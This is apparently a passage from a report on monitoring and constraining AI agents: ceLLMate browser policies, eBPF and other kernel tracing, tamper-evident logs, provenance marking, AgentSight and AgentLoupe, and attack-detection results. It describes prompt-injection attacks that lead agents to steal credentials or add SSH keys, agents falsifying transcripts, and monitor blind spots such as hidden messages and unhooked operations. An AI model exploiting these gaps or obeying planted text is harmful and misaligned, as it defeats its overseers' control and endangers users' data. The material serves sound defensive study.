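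Conditions allow more specific rules, such as a user's limit of 50 dollars per order. To enforce this limit, the extension needs the total when the agent places the order. Amazon shows the total on the checkout page but doesn't include it in the order request, so the extension reads it from the page and stores it. If the agent changes a quantity and orders before the page updates, the extension could approve the order using the old total. The researchers reduce this risk with a small proxy that slows down rapid actions. The agent could also get around the limit by placing two orders of 49 dollars each, so ceLLMate can limit the number of orders too.

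Google's simpler framework for browser agents sets permissions for each site, but according to Meng and colleagues it distinguishes only between read-only and read-write access. In the mail example, archiving and forwarding both change something, so a read-write permission would cover both. ceLLMate could permit one and refuse the other if the mail site used separate requests for them and its sitemap listed both.

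### How well ceLLMate worked

Meng and colleagues tested policy selection separately from enforcement. For selection, they used 209 tasks on shopping, travel and software-development sites and three models from 2025: GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model chose the correct set of policies in at least 94 percent of tasks in every category. On shopping tasks that also required values such as a price limit, the models got both the policies and the values right in 81 to 97 percent of cases.

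The models sometimes left out a necessary permission, which would make the task fail. In other cases they selected permissions the task did not need. For example, when the user asked for a sofa under 300 dollars on a wishlist, a model selected the permission to add items to the shopping cart. The user can correct such a mistake in the confirmation dialog, but only if she reads it carefully.

To test ceLLMate's enforcement, the researchers used two GitLab tasks from the WASP benchmark, commenting on an issue and upvoting one. WASP's planted instructions were too weak to be a demanding test. In the researchers' replication, these instructions succeeded less than 17 percent of the time against OpenAI's o1 and less than 7 percent against the other models. The researchers therefore assumed that the attacker fully controlled the agent, and wrote 12 scripts that carried out the attackers' goals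 directly. ceLLMate blocked all 12, including attempts to delete a project, steal access tokens and add an attacker's SSH key.

This is good evidence that the extension enforces its rules whatever the model does. But the approved policies prohibited all 12 actions, so the test did not include an attack that used only permitted ones. It also covered only one website, whose sitemap the researchers had written by hand. ceLLMate does not examine the contents of comments, so if the user allows an agent to comment on an issue, the agent could still put stolen data in a comment.

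ceLLMate increased page-visit time by 7 to 15 percent. Eleven page visits took 13.93 seconds without it, 14.94 seconds with a sitemap of 100 entries and 16.02 seconds with 300 entries. The model's response time would make this delay hard to notice.

Adoption is likely to be a greater obstacle than speed. Websites have to publish sitemaps and update them whenever their requests change. Meng and colleagues compare this work to writing documentation for programmers and expect developers to do it to protect their users. A shop that profits from agents' purchases may have less reason to make those purchases easy to block. If a sitemap omits or mislabels an action, ceLLMate may give users no added protection against it.

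ceLLMate also does not interpret WebSockets, a type of lasting connection that many sites use for live updates, often in formats of their own. It assumes that the agent cannot open local files, change browser settings or use developer tools, and that no other extension interferes with requests. An agent that controls the whole desktop does not meet these assumptions, because it could open the browser's settings and switch the extension off. Such an agent needs restrictions from the operating system or an administrator as well, so that the browser's rules stay out of its reach.

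## Recording kernel events

An agent can do harm even with the access a narrow policy allows. A kernel trace lets the programmer see afterwards what the agent did with that access and what it tried to do beyond it. The harness also keeps a log, but it contains only what the harness's developers chose to report. If the model writes a script that starts three more programs, the harness may log only one tool request.

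### One program start on Linux

Suppose the agent in the failing-test example runs `cat README.md`. The shell creates a new process, which calls `execve` to load `cat`. Linux has fixed points in its code, called tracepoints, at the entry and exit of system calls, and an administrator can attach an eBPF program to them. Sekar, Kimm and Aich, in *eAudit*, describe a collector built this way. With eAudit, the event reaches the disk as follows:

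1. The process enters `execve`, and the kernel runs the eBPF program attached to that tracepoint.
2. The eBPF program reads the new program's path and arguments and packs them into a short record with the time and the process's identity.
3. It puts the record in a small cache that belongs to the current processor core. When the cache is full, or when it receives an important event such as `execve`, the eBPF program copies its contents to a ring buffer, a block of memory that all cores share and that a user-mode program can read.
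4. The kernel wakes the collector, an ordinary user-mode process, which reads the ring buffer and writes the records to a file.
5. Another program later translates the records into readable text.

The eBPF program runs inside the system call and delays it slightly. The collector runs separately, so `cat` may have finished before its record reaches the disk.

### What the verifier checks

A faulty program inside the kernel could crash the computer, so Linux uses a verifier to check every eBPF program before loading it. The verifier rejects a program unless it can establish that the program accesses memory safely and always finishes. Loops must have a bound and programs may contain only a limited number of instructions, according to *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (Houssel, Levillain and colleagues, 2026). An eBPF program can also call only a small set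 of kernel functions.

These restrictions limit what a tracer can record. For instance, eAudit stores at most 32 arguments and environment variables for a new program because the verifier rejected a version that stored more.

The eBPF verifier checks that a program is safe to run but not that it records events accurately, so a program that reads the wrong field or ignores half the events can still pass. By default, only privileged users can load eBPF programs, so an agent running under an ordinary account can't replace the tracer's programs with its own.

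### Following the agent's processes

A computer constantly starts programs unrelated to the agent, which a tracer can leave out by filtering by process ancestry. The tracer stores the harness's process number in an eBPF map, a table that keeps its contents between runs of the eBPF programs. Whenever a process in the table creates another, the tracer adds the child, and when a process exits, the tracer removes it. For every other event, the eBPF program looks up the current process and ignores the event if the process isn't in the table. Linux reuses process numbers, so if the tracer failed to remove an old entry, it could attribute an unrelated program's actions to the agent.

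Tracking processes by ancestry misses work that the agent hands to a program that was already running, such as Docker's background service. The tracer also has to start before the harness or search for the harness's existing children.

If the agent runs in a container, the tracer can select the container's control group instead. Houssel and colleagues ran two identical containers and traced one of them. In a test that started many processes, tracing raised CPU time by 0.45 percent when the kernel ran the eBPF program only for the chosen container. The increase was 0.85 percent when the program ran for both containers and discarded one container's events, and 1.66 percent when the tracer recorded everything and filtered later.

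Recording events from every process uses the most resources, but it lets an investigator see what programs other than the agent did. If the agent writes a file and the programmer's editor later acts on it, a trace of only the agent's processes contains the write but not the editor's actions.

### Attempts and completed operations

A hook at the entry of a system call runs before the kernel carries out or rejects the request. Suppose the planted comment leads the agent to try to open the credentials file, and the sandbox blocks the attempt. A tracer that hooks only the entry records the same `openat` call it would have recorded if the attempt had succeeded. A hook on the return can read the result, which is either an error code or a number that identifies the open file. Tracers therefore often hook both, to get the arguments at entry and the result on return.

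Houssel and colleagues argue that a provenance graph, which links each process to the files and processes it created, read or changed, should include only operations that took place. They also see value in blocked attempts, which can show what an attacker was trying to do. For an agent, it makes sense to record both completed and blocked operations, each with its result. A blocked attempt to read the credentials file does no damage, but it may be the first sign that a planted comment has misled the model.

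The second hook adds overhead. In a test that created many files, the type of observing program with the least overhead raised CPU time by 7.0 percent with one hook and 10.0 percent with two. A program attached to a Linux security-module hook needed only one hook and raised CPU time by 7.3 percent. The kernel calls these hooks partway through an operation to check whether each security module allows it. If the tracer's program is called last, it runs only for operations that all the other modules have allowed.

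Security-module hooks also make the record harder to falsify. In Linux 6.14, 282 of the 407 system calls take at least one pointer to the program's own memory, so an entry hook is vulnerable to the same time-of-check to time-of-use race as Sandlock's supervisor. By the time the kernel calls a security-module hook, it has copied the arguments into its own memory. However, an operation can fail after every module has allowed it, for example because the disk is full, so the record shows only that the agent had permission.

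### The older Linux audit system

Linux has had a built-in audit system since the mid-2000s. Bengen (2024), in *Detection and Response for Linux without EDR*, calls it "stable, boring technology" and recommends it for logging program starts, file operations, system calls and the decisions of security modules such as AppArmor. An administrator writes rules that select events. The kernel queues records of matching events, and a user-mode program called `auditd` writes them to a file.

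The capture code is a fixed part of the kernel, so nobody has to load anything into it. But an administrator who wants to record something the rules can't express has to change the kernel itself. Houssel and colleagues also note that `auditd` predates containers and does not record which container an event came from.

The audit system is also slow when it has to record a lot. Sekar and colleagues gave it rules for 80 system calls, including every read and write. A script that repeatedly started a small program ran about five times slower, and a file benchmark about eight times slower. The average `auditd` record took 850 bytes, compared with 17 for eAudit, and three minutes of the file benchmark produced 26 GB of logs. A rule that covers only program starts would produce far less data, so the audit system is still a reasonable choice for listing the commands an agent ran.

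### Event Tracing for Windows

On Windows, the corresponding system is Event Tracing for Windows (ETW). Microsoft's *Event Tracing* describes it as a way for programmers to produce events, start and stop tracing sessions, and read events live or from a file. It has three parts:

- A provider is a component that produces events. It can be the kernel, a Windows service or an ordinary application.
- A session collects events from chosen providers in memory, in a file or both.
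- A consumer is a program that reads a session's events, such as a security product.

Trail of Bits' *ETW internals for security research and forensics* reports nearly 1,200 registered ETW providers on one computer. Each provider can send events to up to eight sessions, so a tracer for agents can run alongside other security products.

Elastic's *Kernel ETW is the best ETW* explains the difference between two ways Windows can report the start of `cat` or any other program. The kernel itself logs a ProcessStart event. The Windows security log has a similar event, number 4688, but the kernel passes the data for it to a service, `lsass.exe`, which produces the event. Someone who took control of that service could alter event 4688, whereas interfering with ProcessStart requires kernel-level privileges.

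Events that an application reports about itself are less trustworthy than either, because they come from code inside the application's own process, where other code can change or suppress them. A harness's log has a similar weakness, as OpenAI found when its agents falsified their transcripts. An agent in user mode cannot tamper with the kernel in this way.

Kernel events can still be inaccurate or unhelpful. Elastic warns that a provider may simply repeat data that the application supplied. Many ETW events are meant for troubleshooting, and Windows logs them only when something fails. For example, Windows logs one kernel event for access checks only when it refuses a request, so a tracer that relied on this event would miss the requests it allowed. Such limits are hard to discover because the documentation is thin. Elastic found that Microsoft had documented 116 of 340 older kernel events.

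An event may also identify the process that reported it instead of the one that caused it. If an agent's command creates a scheduled task, the event header gives the process number of `lsass.exe`, which reported the event. To identify the requesting process, Microsoft has added fields to this event and eight others. In Microsoft's example, the fields identify the command-line tool that created the task and the command prompt that started the tool. They also include a key that, unlike a process number, stays unique after a restart.

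### Endpoint Security on macOS

Apple's Endpoint Security framework reports process and file events to security products on macOS. A product subscribes to specific types of event, such as program starts or file writes. Notification events report an operation without delaying it. Authorization events suspend the operation until the product allows or denies it, and macOS shuts down a product that takes too long to respond. The product needs administrator rights and a special permission from Apple. The framework doesn't report most internet connections, so a tracer needs another source for those. According to *eBPF Runtime Observability for Codex CLI*, a guide on a personal website, tools for tracing agents are less developed on macOS than on Linux.

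### Hooks that can refuse an operation

On Linux, the choice of hook determines whether an eBPF program can refuse an operation. A program attached to a tracepoint can read the event and pass it on, but cannot make the system call fail. If a program attached to a security-module hook returns an error code, the kernel refuses the operation. AppArmor and Landlock use the same hooks, which have been available to eBPF programs since Linux 5.7.

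A mistake in an observing program usually spoils the record, while a mistake in a blocking program can stop the computer from working. Sekar and colleagues think this risk is probably why Ubuntu had left the security-module hooks for eBPF turned off. eAudit therefore uses only tracepoints.

Falco, a widely used security monitor, compares events with a set of rules and raises an alert when one matches, but the operation may be over by then. Tetragon, another monitor, can also intervene. The guide to Codex gives a sample Tetragon policy that reports every file Codex opens and every connection it makes. The policy also kills Codex if it loads a kernel module, which is code that runs with the kernel's full privileges.

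Killing a process may not stop an operation that the kernel has already begun. A security-module hook is safer for operations that must never happen, because it can refuse them.

The sample policy also selects events by the path of the Codex program. `cat` and the shell have different paths, so the policy has to include Codex's descendant processes explicitly, or it will miss most of what the agent does.

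The guide recommends observing almost everything and blocking only what no task could require. An agent's file access and network connections change with each request, so a strict rule that suits a web server would soon interrupt a coding agent.

### Events lost under load

If the kernel produces records faster than the collector can read them, the buffer fills up. The tracer then has to discard records or slow down the program it is tracing. Two groups of researchers measured how often common tools lose records:

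| Tool | Share lost in Sekar and colleagues' file benchmark | Share lost in Houssel and colleagues' tests |
|---|---|---|
| Linux audit | None, but the benchmark ran about 8 times slower | 91–99%, measured through SPADE, a system built on it |
| CamFlow | About 66% | About 95% for files and network, none for processes |
| ProvBPF | About 98% | Over 90% in most tests |
| Sysdig | About 60% | Considerable |
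| Tetragon and Tracee | About 90% | Considerable |
| eAudit | None | None |

The results for Linux audit seem to conflict, which may be partly due to differences in its settings. When its queue is full, Linux audit can either make programs wait or drop records, depending on those settings. SPADE may also lose records. *Ellipsis* (2022) found that Linux audit itself lost events when it traced the control software of a small drone. This happened whenever the control loop ran more than 100 times a second, even with a queue of 50,000 records.

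Most of these benchmarks make system calls as fast as the computer allows, while an agent spends much of its time waiting for the model. But agents also compile code, and when Sekar and colleagues compiled the Linux kernel, Sysdig kept nearly all the records, while Tetragon and Tracee lost a significant share. Sekar and colleagues acknowledge that those two tools may not have been designed to log every system call. A tracer that follows only the agent's program starts, file openings and connections has far less to record.

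Event losses also affect security on Windows. *Kellect* (2022) reports that two existing ETW collectors lost data in practice. Gandhi, Banerjee and colleagues found that the audit systems they examined did not log the vast majority of attack events (*Rethinking System Audit Architectures for High Event Coverage and Synchronous Log Availability*, 2023).

eAudit avoids loss mainly by handling records in batches. On a 12-core computer, it took about 0.8 microseconds to put a message in the ring buffer and 2.9 to wake the collector. Doing both for every system call would add 3.7 microseconds each time, which limits the tracer to a few hundred thousand calls per second. Programs on several cores can make millions.

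Let *p* be the number of records in each message, *w* the number of messages before the kernel wakes the collector, and *N* the number of cores. If *t*q is the time to queue a message and *t*s the time to wake the collector, the added time per record is

*O* = *t*q/*p* + *t*s/(*wp*)

and the largest number of records waiting in memory is

*L* = (*N* + *w*)*p*

Larger messages save time but leave more records in memory, where an attacker with administrator rights could erase them. Sekar and colleagues gave both concerns equal weight by minimising *O* × *L*. *p* cancels out of this product, and the best *w* is √(*N* × *t*s/*t*q), which is between 6 and 7 on that computer. They set *w* to 8, because the product hardly changes for *w* between 5 and 10, and *p* to 100. These settings reduce the added time to about 0.01 microseconds per record and leave at most 2,000 records waiting. Important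 events such as `execve` do not wait for a full message.

With these settings, eAudit lost no events at about 17 million system calls per second. Houssel and colleagues, who did not develop eAudit, also found no losses. They point out that it does less work because it writes a plain stream of events, while the tools that lost the most were also building a provenance graph. With eAudit, that graph still has to be built later, but delaying the analysis does less harm than losing evidence.

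The operator needs a count of discarded records with any tracing tool. Without one, the operator cannot tell whether a gap in the log means that records were lost or that the agent did nothing.

### What a complete trace omits

Even a tracer that loses no events records only those its hooks cover. Between system calls, a program works in its own memory without involving the kernel. If a script reads the credentials file and the source file and then sends 2,000 bytes to the issue tracker, the trace contains both reads and the transfer, but it does not show whether the bytes came from the credentials, the source code or neither. eAudit also omits the contents of reads and writes, so when the agent edits the failing test, the record does not show whether the agent corrected the test or deleted the check that failed.

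Recording the contents of network traffic in the kernel would not help much when the traffic is encrypted, because a program normally encrypts its data before calling the kernel to send it. To read the unencrypted message, a tool has to intercept it inside the program, as AgentSight does with the agent's requests to the model, or at a proxy that decrypts the traffic.

The trace is also limited to the local computer. If the agent sends a request that deletes a project on a remote server, the kernel records a connection and some outgoing data. The deletion appears only in the server's logs, if the server keeps them.

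Events without a hook leave no record. For instance, a program can map a file into its memory and then read or change the file without a system call for each access. Cui and colleagues list this among the things their tracer misses. A tracer can still record the mapping request, which shows that the program had access to the file but not what it did there. Security-module hooks have gaps too. Houssel and colleagues cite a study of Linux 4.3 that found several ways to pass data between processes without reaching one of these hooks. Kernel developers have since added hooks for some of them. None of the developers whose tools Houssel and colleagues surveyed had checked whether their set of hooks was complete.

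When an agent runs in a virtual machine (VM), a tracer on the host records little of what the agent does, because the host's kernel doesn't receive the names of the files the agent opens. The tracer has to run in the guest kernel, where an agent that gains administrator rights in the VM could tamper with it.

### Protecting the log

A log is useful as evidence only if the agent cannot rewrite it. The simplest protection is to run the collector under an account the agent cannot use, and to deny the agent's account permission to write to the log or stop the collector. This fails if the agent obtains administrator rights, or if the programmer's account lets the agent run administrator commands without a password.

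Mishra and Sekar's *Sealing the Window* extends eAudit with WinSeal, which sends each batch of records to a server as soon as the collector receives it. The server accepts new records but does not let the sending computer change or delete old ones, so an intruder on that computer can erase only the records not yet sent.

The length of that wait matters because attacks can be fast. Mishra and Sekar tested attacks on three recent Linux flaws, and all gained administrator rights within 15 milliseconds. eAudit's records could wait about 100 milliseconds, and even several seconds on a quiet computer, where its caches took a long time to fill. Such delays are a serious problem for tracing an agent, which may run one command and then wait for the model. WinSeal empties the caches promptly, so its records waited between 0.7 and 5 milliseconds on average and never more than 10. In tests, its total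 overhead, including eAudit's, was 9.5 percent.

Copying depends on the network. During an interruption, records accumulate on the original machine, and a laptop may be offline for hours. A hash chain can show whether somebody changed the records in the meantime. A hash function turns any data into a short value, and finding different data with the same value is impractical. In a chain, each value depends on the current record and the value before it:

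*h*₁ = H(*h*₀, record 1)  
*h*₂ = H(*h*₁, record 2)  
*h*₃ = H(*h*₂, record 3)

Here H is the hash function and *h*₀ is a fixed starting value. Suppose the agent reads the credentials and sends them out, and an intruder later changes the second record to hide the theft. With invented short values, the chain looks like this:

| | Original record | Original value | Record after the change | Recalculated value |
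|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shell starts a script | 4f1a | Shell starts a script | 4f1a |
| 2 | Script reads the credentials file | 9c37 | Script reads the README file | e05b |
| 3 | Script connects to an outside address | 21d8 | Script connects to an outside address | 7a66 |

The third record is the same in both versions, but its value has changed because it depends on the second. If the programmer kept 21d8 on another machine, she can recalculate the chain, get 7a66 and know that the log is not the original. If she kept all three values, she can also tell from the first mismatch that the change begins at record 2.

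She needs a copy that the intruder can't reach. Anyone can calculate a plain hash, so an intruder who controls the whole log could replace 9c37 and 21d8 with recalculated values, and the altered chain would still be consistent.

A secret key solves this without sending out a value for every record. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib et al., 2025) presents Nitro, which uses eBPF to calculate a tag for each record from the key, the record and the previous tag. Nitro shares its first key with the auditor, then derives a new key after every record and overwrites the old one. An intruder who gains administrator rights after the theft finds only the current key, which cannot produce valid tags for earlier records.

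Nitro also encrypts the tags it stores on disk. Otherwise an intruder could delete the latest records and present an older tag as the current one.

If each tag depends on the one before it and one record is accidentally lost, the auditor can no longer verify the records after it. WinSeal avoids this by numbering the records and deriving each key from the record's number. The auditor can then detect a lost record from its missing number and still verify the rest. With these tags, WinSeal's total overhead rises to 15 percent.

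Checking the chain and the numbers will not detect an event that the tracer never recorded. If no hook covers the script's read of the credentials file, the log contains only the first and third events in the example. The system chains them together and numbers them 1 and 2, so every check succeeds.

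## Linking events to their causes and to the model's instructions

Even a complete, unaltered log is only a list of events. One entry might record a script written by the model creating a settings file, and another, many hours and thousands of entries later, a nightly job sending data to an outside address. If the job acted on that file, the programmer has to connect the two entries to learn that the agent caused the transfer. To learn why, she also has to connect the script to what the model had read before writing it. Kernel records contain most of the information needed for the first connection but very little for the second.

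### Four rules for passing on a mark

A provenance graph, whose edges link processes and files, makes the first connection. Agent-Warden, the tracer by Cui and colleagues, builds such a graph by marking the agent's main process and passing the mark on according to four rules:

1. Parent to child: a new process inherits its parent's mark and keeps it when it loads a different program.
2. Process to file: when a marked process writes to a file, the file gets the mark.
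3. File to reader: when a process reads a marked file, the process gets the mark.
4. Exiting child to parent: when a marked process ends, its parent gets the mark.

The fourth rule, the exit rule, exists because scripts do much of their work through short-lived programs. For example, a script might run `cat` to read a marked file and then write the text to a log. `cat` gets the mark from the file, but the text reaches the script through a pipe, which Agent-Warden does not track. The exit rule passes the mark to the script when `cat` ends, so the log gets the mark too.

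Renaming a file does not pass on a mark. The file keeps any mark it already had because Agent-Warden attaches marks to the inode, the kernel's record of a file, rather than to the file's name.

Cui and colleagues also express the rules in Boolean algebra. Number all the processes and files, and let *τ* be a row of zeros and ones with a 1 for each marked item. Each event has a matrix *C* that contains a single 1, in the row of the event's source and the column of its target. When a process starts another process, writes to a file or exits, the source is that process. When it reads a file, the source is the file, because the data flows from the file to the process. The state after the event is

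*τ*(*t*+1) = *τ*(*t*) ∨ (*τ*(*t*) ⊗ *C*(*t*))

Here ⊗ is matrix multiplication with "and" in place of multiplication and "or" in place of addition, and ∨ combines two rows entry by entry with "or". Because *C* has only one 1, the product has a 1 at the target if the source has a mark, and is zero otherwise. Because of the ∨, no event removes an existing mark.

Instead of building these matrices, Agent-Warden checks in the kernel whether each event's source is marked and, if so, marks the target. It also sends the edge to a user-mode program, which assembles the graph later.

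### A settings file and a nightly job

Suppose the agent's shell starts a script that writes a settings file in the project. That night, the system's scheduler starts a job that reads the file. The agent did not start the job and has long since exited. With the entries of *τ* in the order shell, script, file, job, the marks spread like this:

| Event | Position of the 1 in *C* | State afterwards |
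|---|---|---|
| The agent starts | None | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| The shell starts the script | Row "shell", column "script" | (1, 1, 0, 0) |
| The script writes the file | Row "script", column "file" | (1, 1, 1, 0) |
| The job reads the file | Row "file", column "job" | (1, 1, 1, 1) |

In the last step, multiplying (1, 1, 1, 0) by *C* gives (0, 0, 0, 1), and combining the two rows gives (1, 1, 1, 1). If the job had read the file before the script wrote to it, the file's entry would still have been 0 and the job would have stayed unmarked. A tracer that follows only the harness and its descendants would have missed the job in either case.

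The mark by itself shows only that the job is somehow connected to the agent. To find out how, the programmer follows the graph's edges back from the job to the file, the script and the shell.

Cui and colleagues tested a similar chain. An agent's script wrote a temporary file, and another command renamed it. A monitoring script that was already running then read the file and wrote to its own log. Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain in all 120 runs, 30 for each of two versions of the tracer on each of two computers. Langfuse, a tool that records what an agent's application reports about itself, had no record of the monitoring script. Because the researchers had written the chain in advance, the test confirms that the tracer follows its rules but does not measure how many irrelevant processes those rules mark in ordinary use.

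### Files that many programs read

That number could be large. Suppose the agent's script changes one line in a settings file that every new terminal reads, to give the command prompt a different colour. Each terminal the programmer then opens reads the file and gets the mark, and so does every program she starts there. If she opens ten terminals and runs 50 programs in each, 510 processes get the mark, along with every file they write, although the agent started none of those processes and changed only the prompt's colour.

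The exit rule also spreads marks upwards, from child to parent. When the nightly job in the example ends, it passes its mark to the scheduler. The scheduler then passes the mark to every job it starts, whether or not that job reads the settings file. The rule can create false links, because a parent may never use what its child produced, but Cui and colleagues chose it anyway to avoid losing true links.

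Researchers call this problem dependency explosion. The graph makes it less serious than the count suggests, because an investigator usually starts from one suspicious event and follows the edges backwards. If the only path from a suspicious program to the agent runs through the colour setting, she can dismiss it. But someone still has to check, and an automatic rule that raised an alarm whenever a marked process connected to the internet would soon be useless.

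### Agent-Warden's cost and scope

Agent-Warden added 0.2 to 3.5 percent to the running time of a test that created processes and read, wrote and renamed files 1,000 times in quick succession. On a desktop processor, the version that keeps marks in a table added 0.2 percent, and the version that attaches them to kernel objects added 1.1 percent. Both added 3.5 percent on a slower ARM processor. Cui and colleagues do not report whether the tracer lost any events under this load.

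The marking rules cover processes and regular files, and rely on the kernel being sound. A mark does not travel through a network connection, shared memory or a local socket. If the agent asks Docker's background service to start a program, that program gets no mark unless it reads a marked file. Agent-Warden also misses file operations that go through `io_uring`, a Linux interface for submitting many operations at once. Files lose their marks when the computer restarts, and may lose them earlier if the kernel runs short of memory and discards its copy of the inode. A job that runs after a restart would therefore break the chain in the example.

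### Joining the model's messages to kernel events

Agent-Warden does not record what the model read or wrote. AgentSight, the tool by Zheng and colleagues, collects both kinds of evidence and tries to join them:

1. eBPF programs attached to the encryption library copy the agent's requests to the model before encryption, and the model's responses after decryption.
2. Other eBPF programs record program starts, file openings and connections by the agent and its descendants.
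3. A user-mode program links each model response to the events that seem to follow from it.
4. A second language model reads the linked trace and judges whether the agent's actions fit its task.

The third step relies on three signals. The process that acted should descend from the agent, the action should come within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after the response, and the action's arguments should match the response's text. For example, if the model's response contains a command that reads the credentials file, and a child of the harness opens that file 80 milliseconds later, all three signals are present.

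In the test with the planted web page, AgentSight recorded 521 events, which this step merged into 37. The second model gave the trace a high attack score and flagged the agent's actions as inconsistent with its stated goal. A log with only the kernel events would have shown the theft, but not the hidden prompt that led to it.

The method depends on reaching the unencrypted text. According to the tool's current documentation from Zheng and colleagues, Claude Code and programs that run on Node.js contain their own copy of the encryption library, so AgentSight has to find the right place to read the text in each program. It can't read Cursor's traffic. For Cursor, and when it runs without administrator rights, AgentSight can use the session files that the agent saves. These files are convenient for studying cost or slow steps, but they come from the software under observation, so using them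 gives up the main security advantage of kernel tracing. Because the recordings contain prompts and responses, they also need protection.

Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, measured AgentSight's overhead again on similar tasks. The two sets of results are as follows:

| Task | Time without AgentSight, original test | Time with AgentSight, original test | Increase, original test | Increase, later test |
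|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 4.9% | 2.5% |
| Compiling a repository | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.4% | 1.7% |

Zheng and colleagues report an overhead of under 3 percent, averaged over three tasks. They ran each task three times, and Bao and colleagues ran theirs five times. Neither group reports the variation between runs, although a model's response time can easily change by several seconds. Both sets of results suggest that the overhead is small, but they are too rough to rank the tasks.

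### Missing and false links

The 500-millisecond limit works for a command that runs immediately. If the model writes a script that waits ten minutes before connecting to an outside address, the connection falls outside that limit. Argument matching may also miss it, since the script can assemble the address from pieces that never appear together in the model's response.

Closeness in time can also suggest a false link. Suppose the agent has started a program that rebuilds the project whenever a file changes. The programmer saves a file in her editor just after the model has responded to something else, and the rebuild starts 200 milliseconds after the response. The rebuild process descends from the agent and starts within the time window, but the programmer's save caused it. Of the three signals, only the arguments count against the link, and Zheng and colleagues give no rule for cases where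 the signals disagree.

Wong and Chen (2026) argue in *ExecWeave* that a false link can do more damage than an admitted gap, because it attributes one agent's action to another. Their tool compares the command in a tool request with the processes that started within a limited time, normally three seconds at most. If exactly one process matches, the tool adds a link and labels it as an inference, not proof of cause. If several match, it adds no link. In a test with several matching processes, it correctly added none, while a variant that always picked the nearest process created false links.

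This caution failed when the true process was missing from the record and one other process fitted the command, because the tool then linked the request to the wrong process. ExecWeave is prone to this error because its portable version checks the list of running processes at intervals and can miss a short-lived program. With a check every 20 milliseconds, it recorded 18 of 30 processes that lasted about 16 milliseconds. With a check every 500 milliseconds, it recorded none. The frequent checks also added between 62 and 409 percent to the running time of three test programs. Kernel hooks don't have these gaps between checks, but a tracer that loses events under load could lead to the same error.

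### A label for each model interaction

AgentLoupe, the tool by Bao and colleagues, labels events as they are recorded, so the records don't have to be joined afterwards. When an eBPF program detects a new prompt in the unencrypted traffic, it gives the sending thread a numbered label. The label then passes to child processes, to files they write and to programs that open those files, much like Agent-Warden's mark. It also passes through sockets. Every recorded event carries its label, so an investigator can trace a file access directly to one exchange with the model.

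The label would persist in the ten-minute example. In one test, the agent set up a scheduled task that opened a connection after the agent had exited. AgentLoupe traced the connection back to the model interaction that produced the task's script. In another test, one session planted an instruction in a project file, and a later session read and followed it. AgentLoupe kept the two sessions' labels separate and recorded a link between them.

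Starting a new label with each independent prompt also limits dependency explosion. An agent that opens the planted file doesn't keep the old label for the rest of its work, whereas it would keep Agent-Warden's mark. Users can set labels to expire and can exclude paths that cause false links, though excluding a path may also hide a true link.

Bao and colleagues describe the resulting links as definitive, which overstates them. A label shows that an event came from a process or file connected to a particular prompt, but a harness might also check for updates or save its settings under that label without any request from the model. The researchers have not measured how often labels are wrong or missing. They argue from AgentSight's design that it would fail in their two cases, and list a direct comparison as future work. AgentLoupe slowed the three tasks by 4.5 to 8 percent.

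### The second model's judgement

Even a correct link may not explain an action, because any reasons the model states in the captured text may not be the real ones. If the model writes that it needs the credentials file to configure a test, that reason is plausible, but no kernel event can confirm or refute it.

The second model also reads text that an attacker may have written. In the failing-test example, the stranger's comment is part of the prompt that AgentSight records, so the second model receives it too. The comment could include a sentence meant for that model, such as a false claim that the project's owner has approved the upload. Because the second model only reports on the trace, misleading it causes no further system calls, but a wrong verdict may be enough for the stranger to succeed.

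Removing text from outside sources would reduce this risk. For example, the judge could receive the user's request and the kernel events but not the comment. It would then have less information about why the agent changed course, and file names and command arguments can still contain an attacker's text.

Zheng and colleagues describe three problems that AgentSight found: the injection, an agent that kept repeating a failed search, and a group of six agents that delayed one another by locking files. These case studies do not establish how reliable the judge is, because they include only problems that AgentSight found. To estimate how many attacks it misses and how often it raises false alarms, they would need many labelled sessions, including harmless ones.

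### Detection on labelled sessions

King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built such a collection for *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, but they did not test AgentSight on it. The collection contains 4,047 sessions of a coding agent, some harmless and others with one of 17 kinds of attack. Each session ran in its own container with its own tracer, so the researchers could be sure which session each system call came from.

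Ten trained or prompted detectors scored each session from the kernel trace, the application's records, or both. The application's records were the user's prompt, the tool descriptions and the transcript. The reported metric is the area under the curve, which is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless session. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

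Combining both records gave the best results for all ten detectors on kinds of attack they had trained on, and for seven of them on families of attack left out of the training. XGBoost, a standard method based on decision trees, scored 0.750 with the kernel trace and 0.850 with both records. The highest score overall was 0.922, from a small language model trained on summaries of the kernel trace alone. This suggests that a judging model can be useful without reading the agent's conversation.

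The default rules of Falco, a security monitor, scored only 0.572. Falco's developers wrote those rules for servers, where starting a shell or reading a configuration file is often unusual, but coding agents do both all the time.

The average scores for some of the attacks show where each record helps:

| Attack | Application's records | Kernel trace | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying credentials into a log without mentioning it | 0.586 | 0.976 | 0.970 |
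| Reading credentials directly | 0.876 | 0.882 | 0.978 |
| Planting misleading references in retrieved text | 0.906 | 0.703 | 0.927 |
| Steering the agent's preferences | 0.687 | 0.701 | 0.834 |

Copying credentials into a log leaves a clear series of system calls but no trace in the transcript. Misleading references mainly change the text the agent reads and writes, so the system calls look ordinary.

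These results probably overstate the detectors' performance somewhat. King and colleagues counted a session as an attack only if its effect appeared in the kernel trace or the application's records, so an attack that left no evidence in either could not count as a miss. They name three kinds of attack that neither record can reveal: changes to the content a tool returns, signals in the timing of calls, and messages hidden in blank spaces. Some detectors had also learned patterns specific to one agent. When the researchers switched to another model and harness, one detector's score fell to 0.662, largely because the new harness seldom used the temporary directory.

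A detector with a good ranking score can still raise many false alarms. Suppose 10 of 10,000 sessions are attacks, and a detector catches 9 of them but wrongly flags 5 percent of the harmless ones. It raises about 509 alarms, about 500 of which are false. Kernel traces scored this way are more useful for choosing which sessions to inspect than for stopping agents automatically.

Detectors that use only the application's records can also do well on their own tests. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), which checks where the values in a tool request came from, blocked 96.8 percent of attacks and scored 96.4 percent on keeping harmless work running. Its results were lower for agents that work with GitHub, because legitimate requests there often use values from issue text, as in the failing-test example. These percentages are for individual tool requests, so they are not comparable with King and colleagues'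 scores for whole sessions.

### Writing instructions as kernel rules

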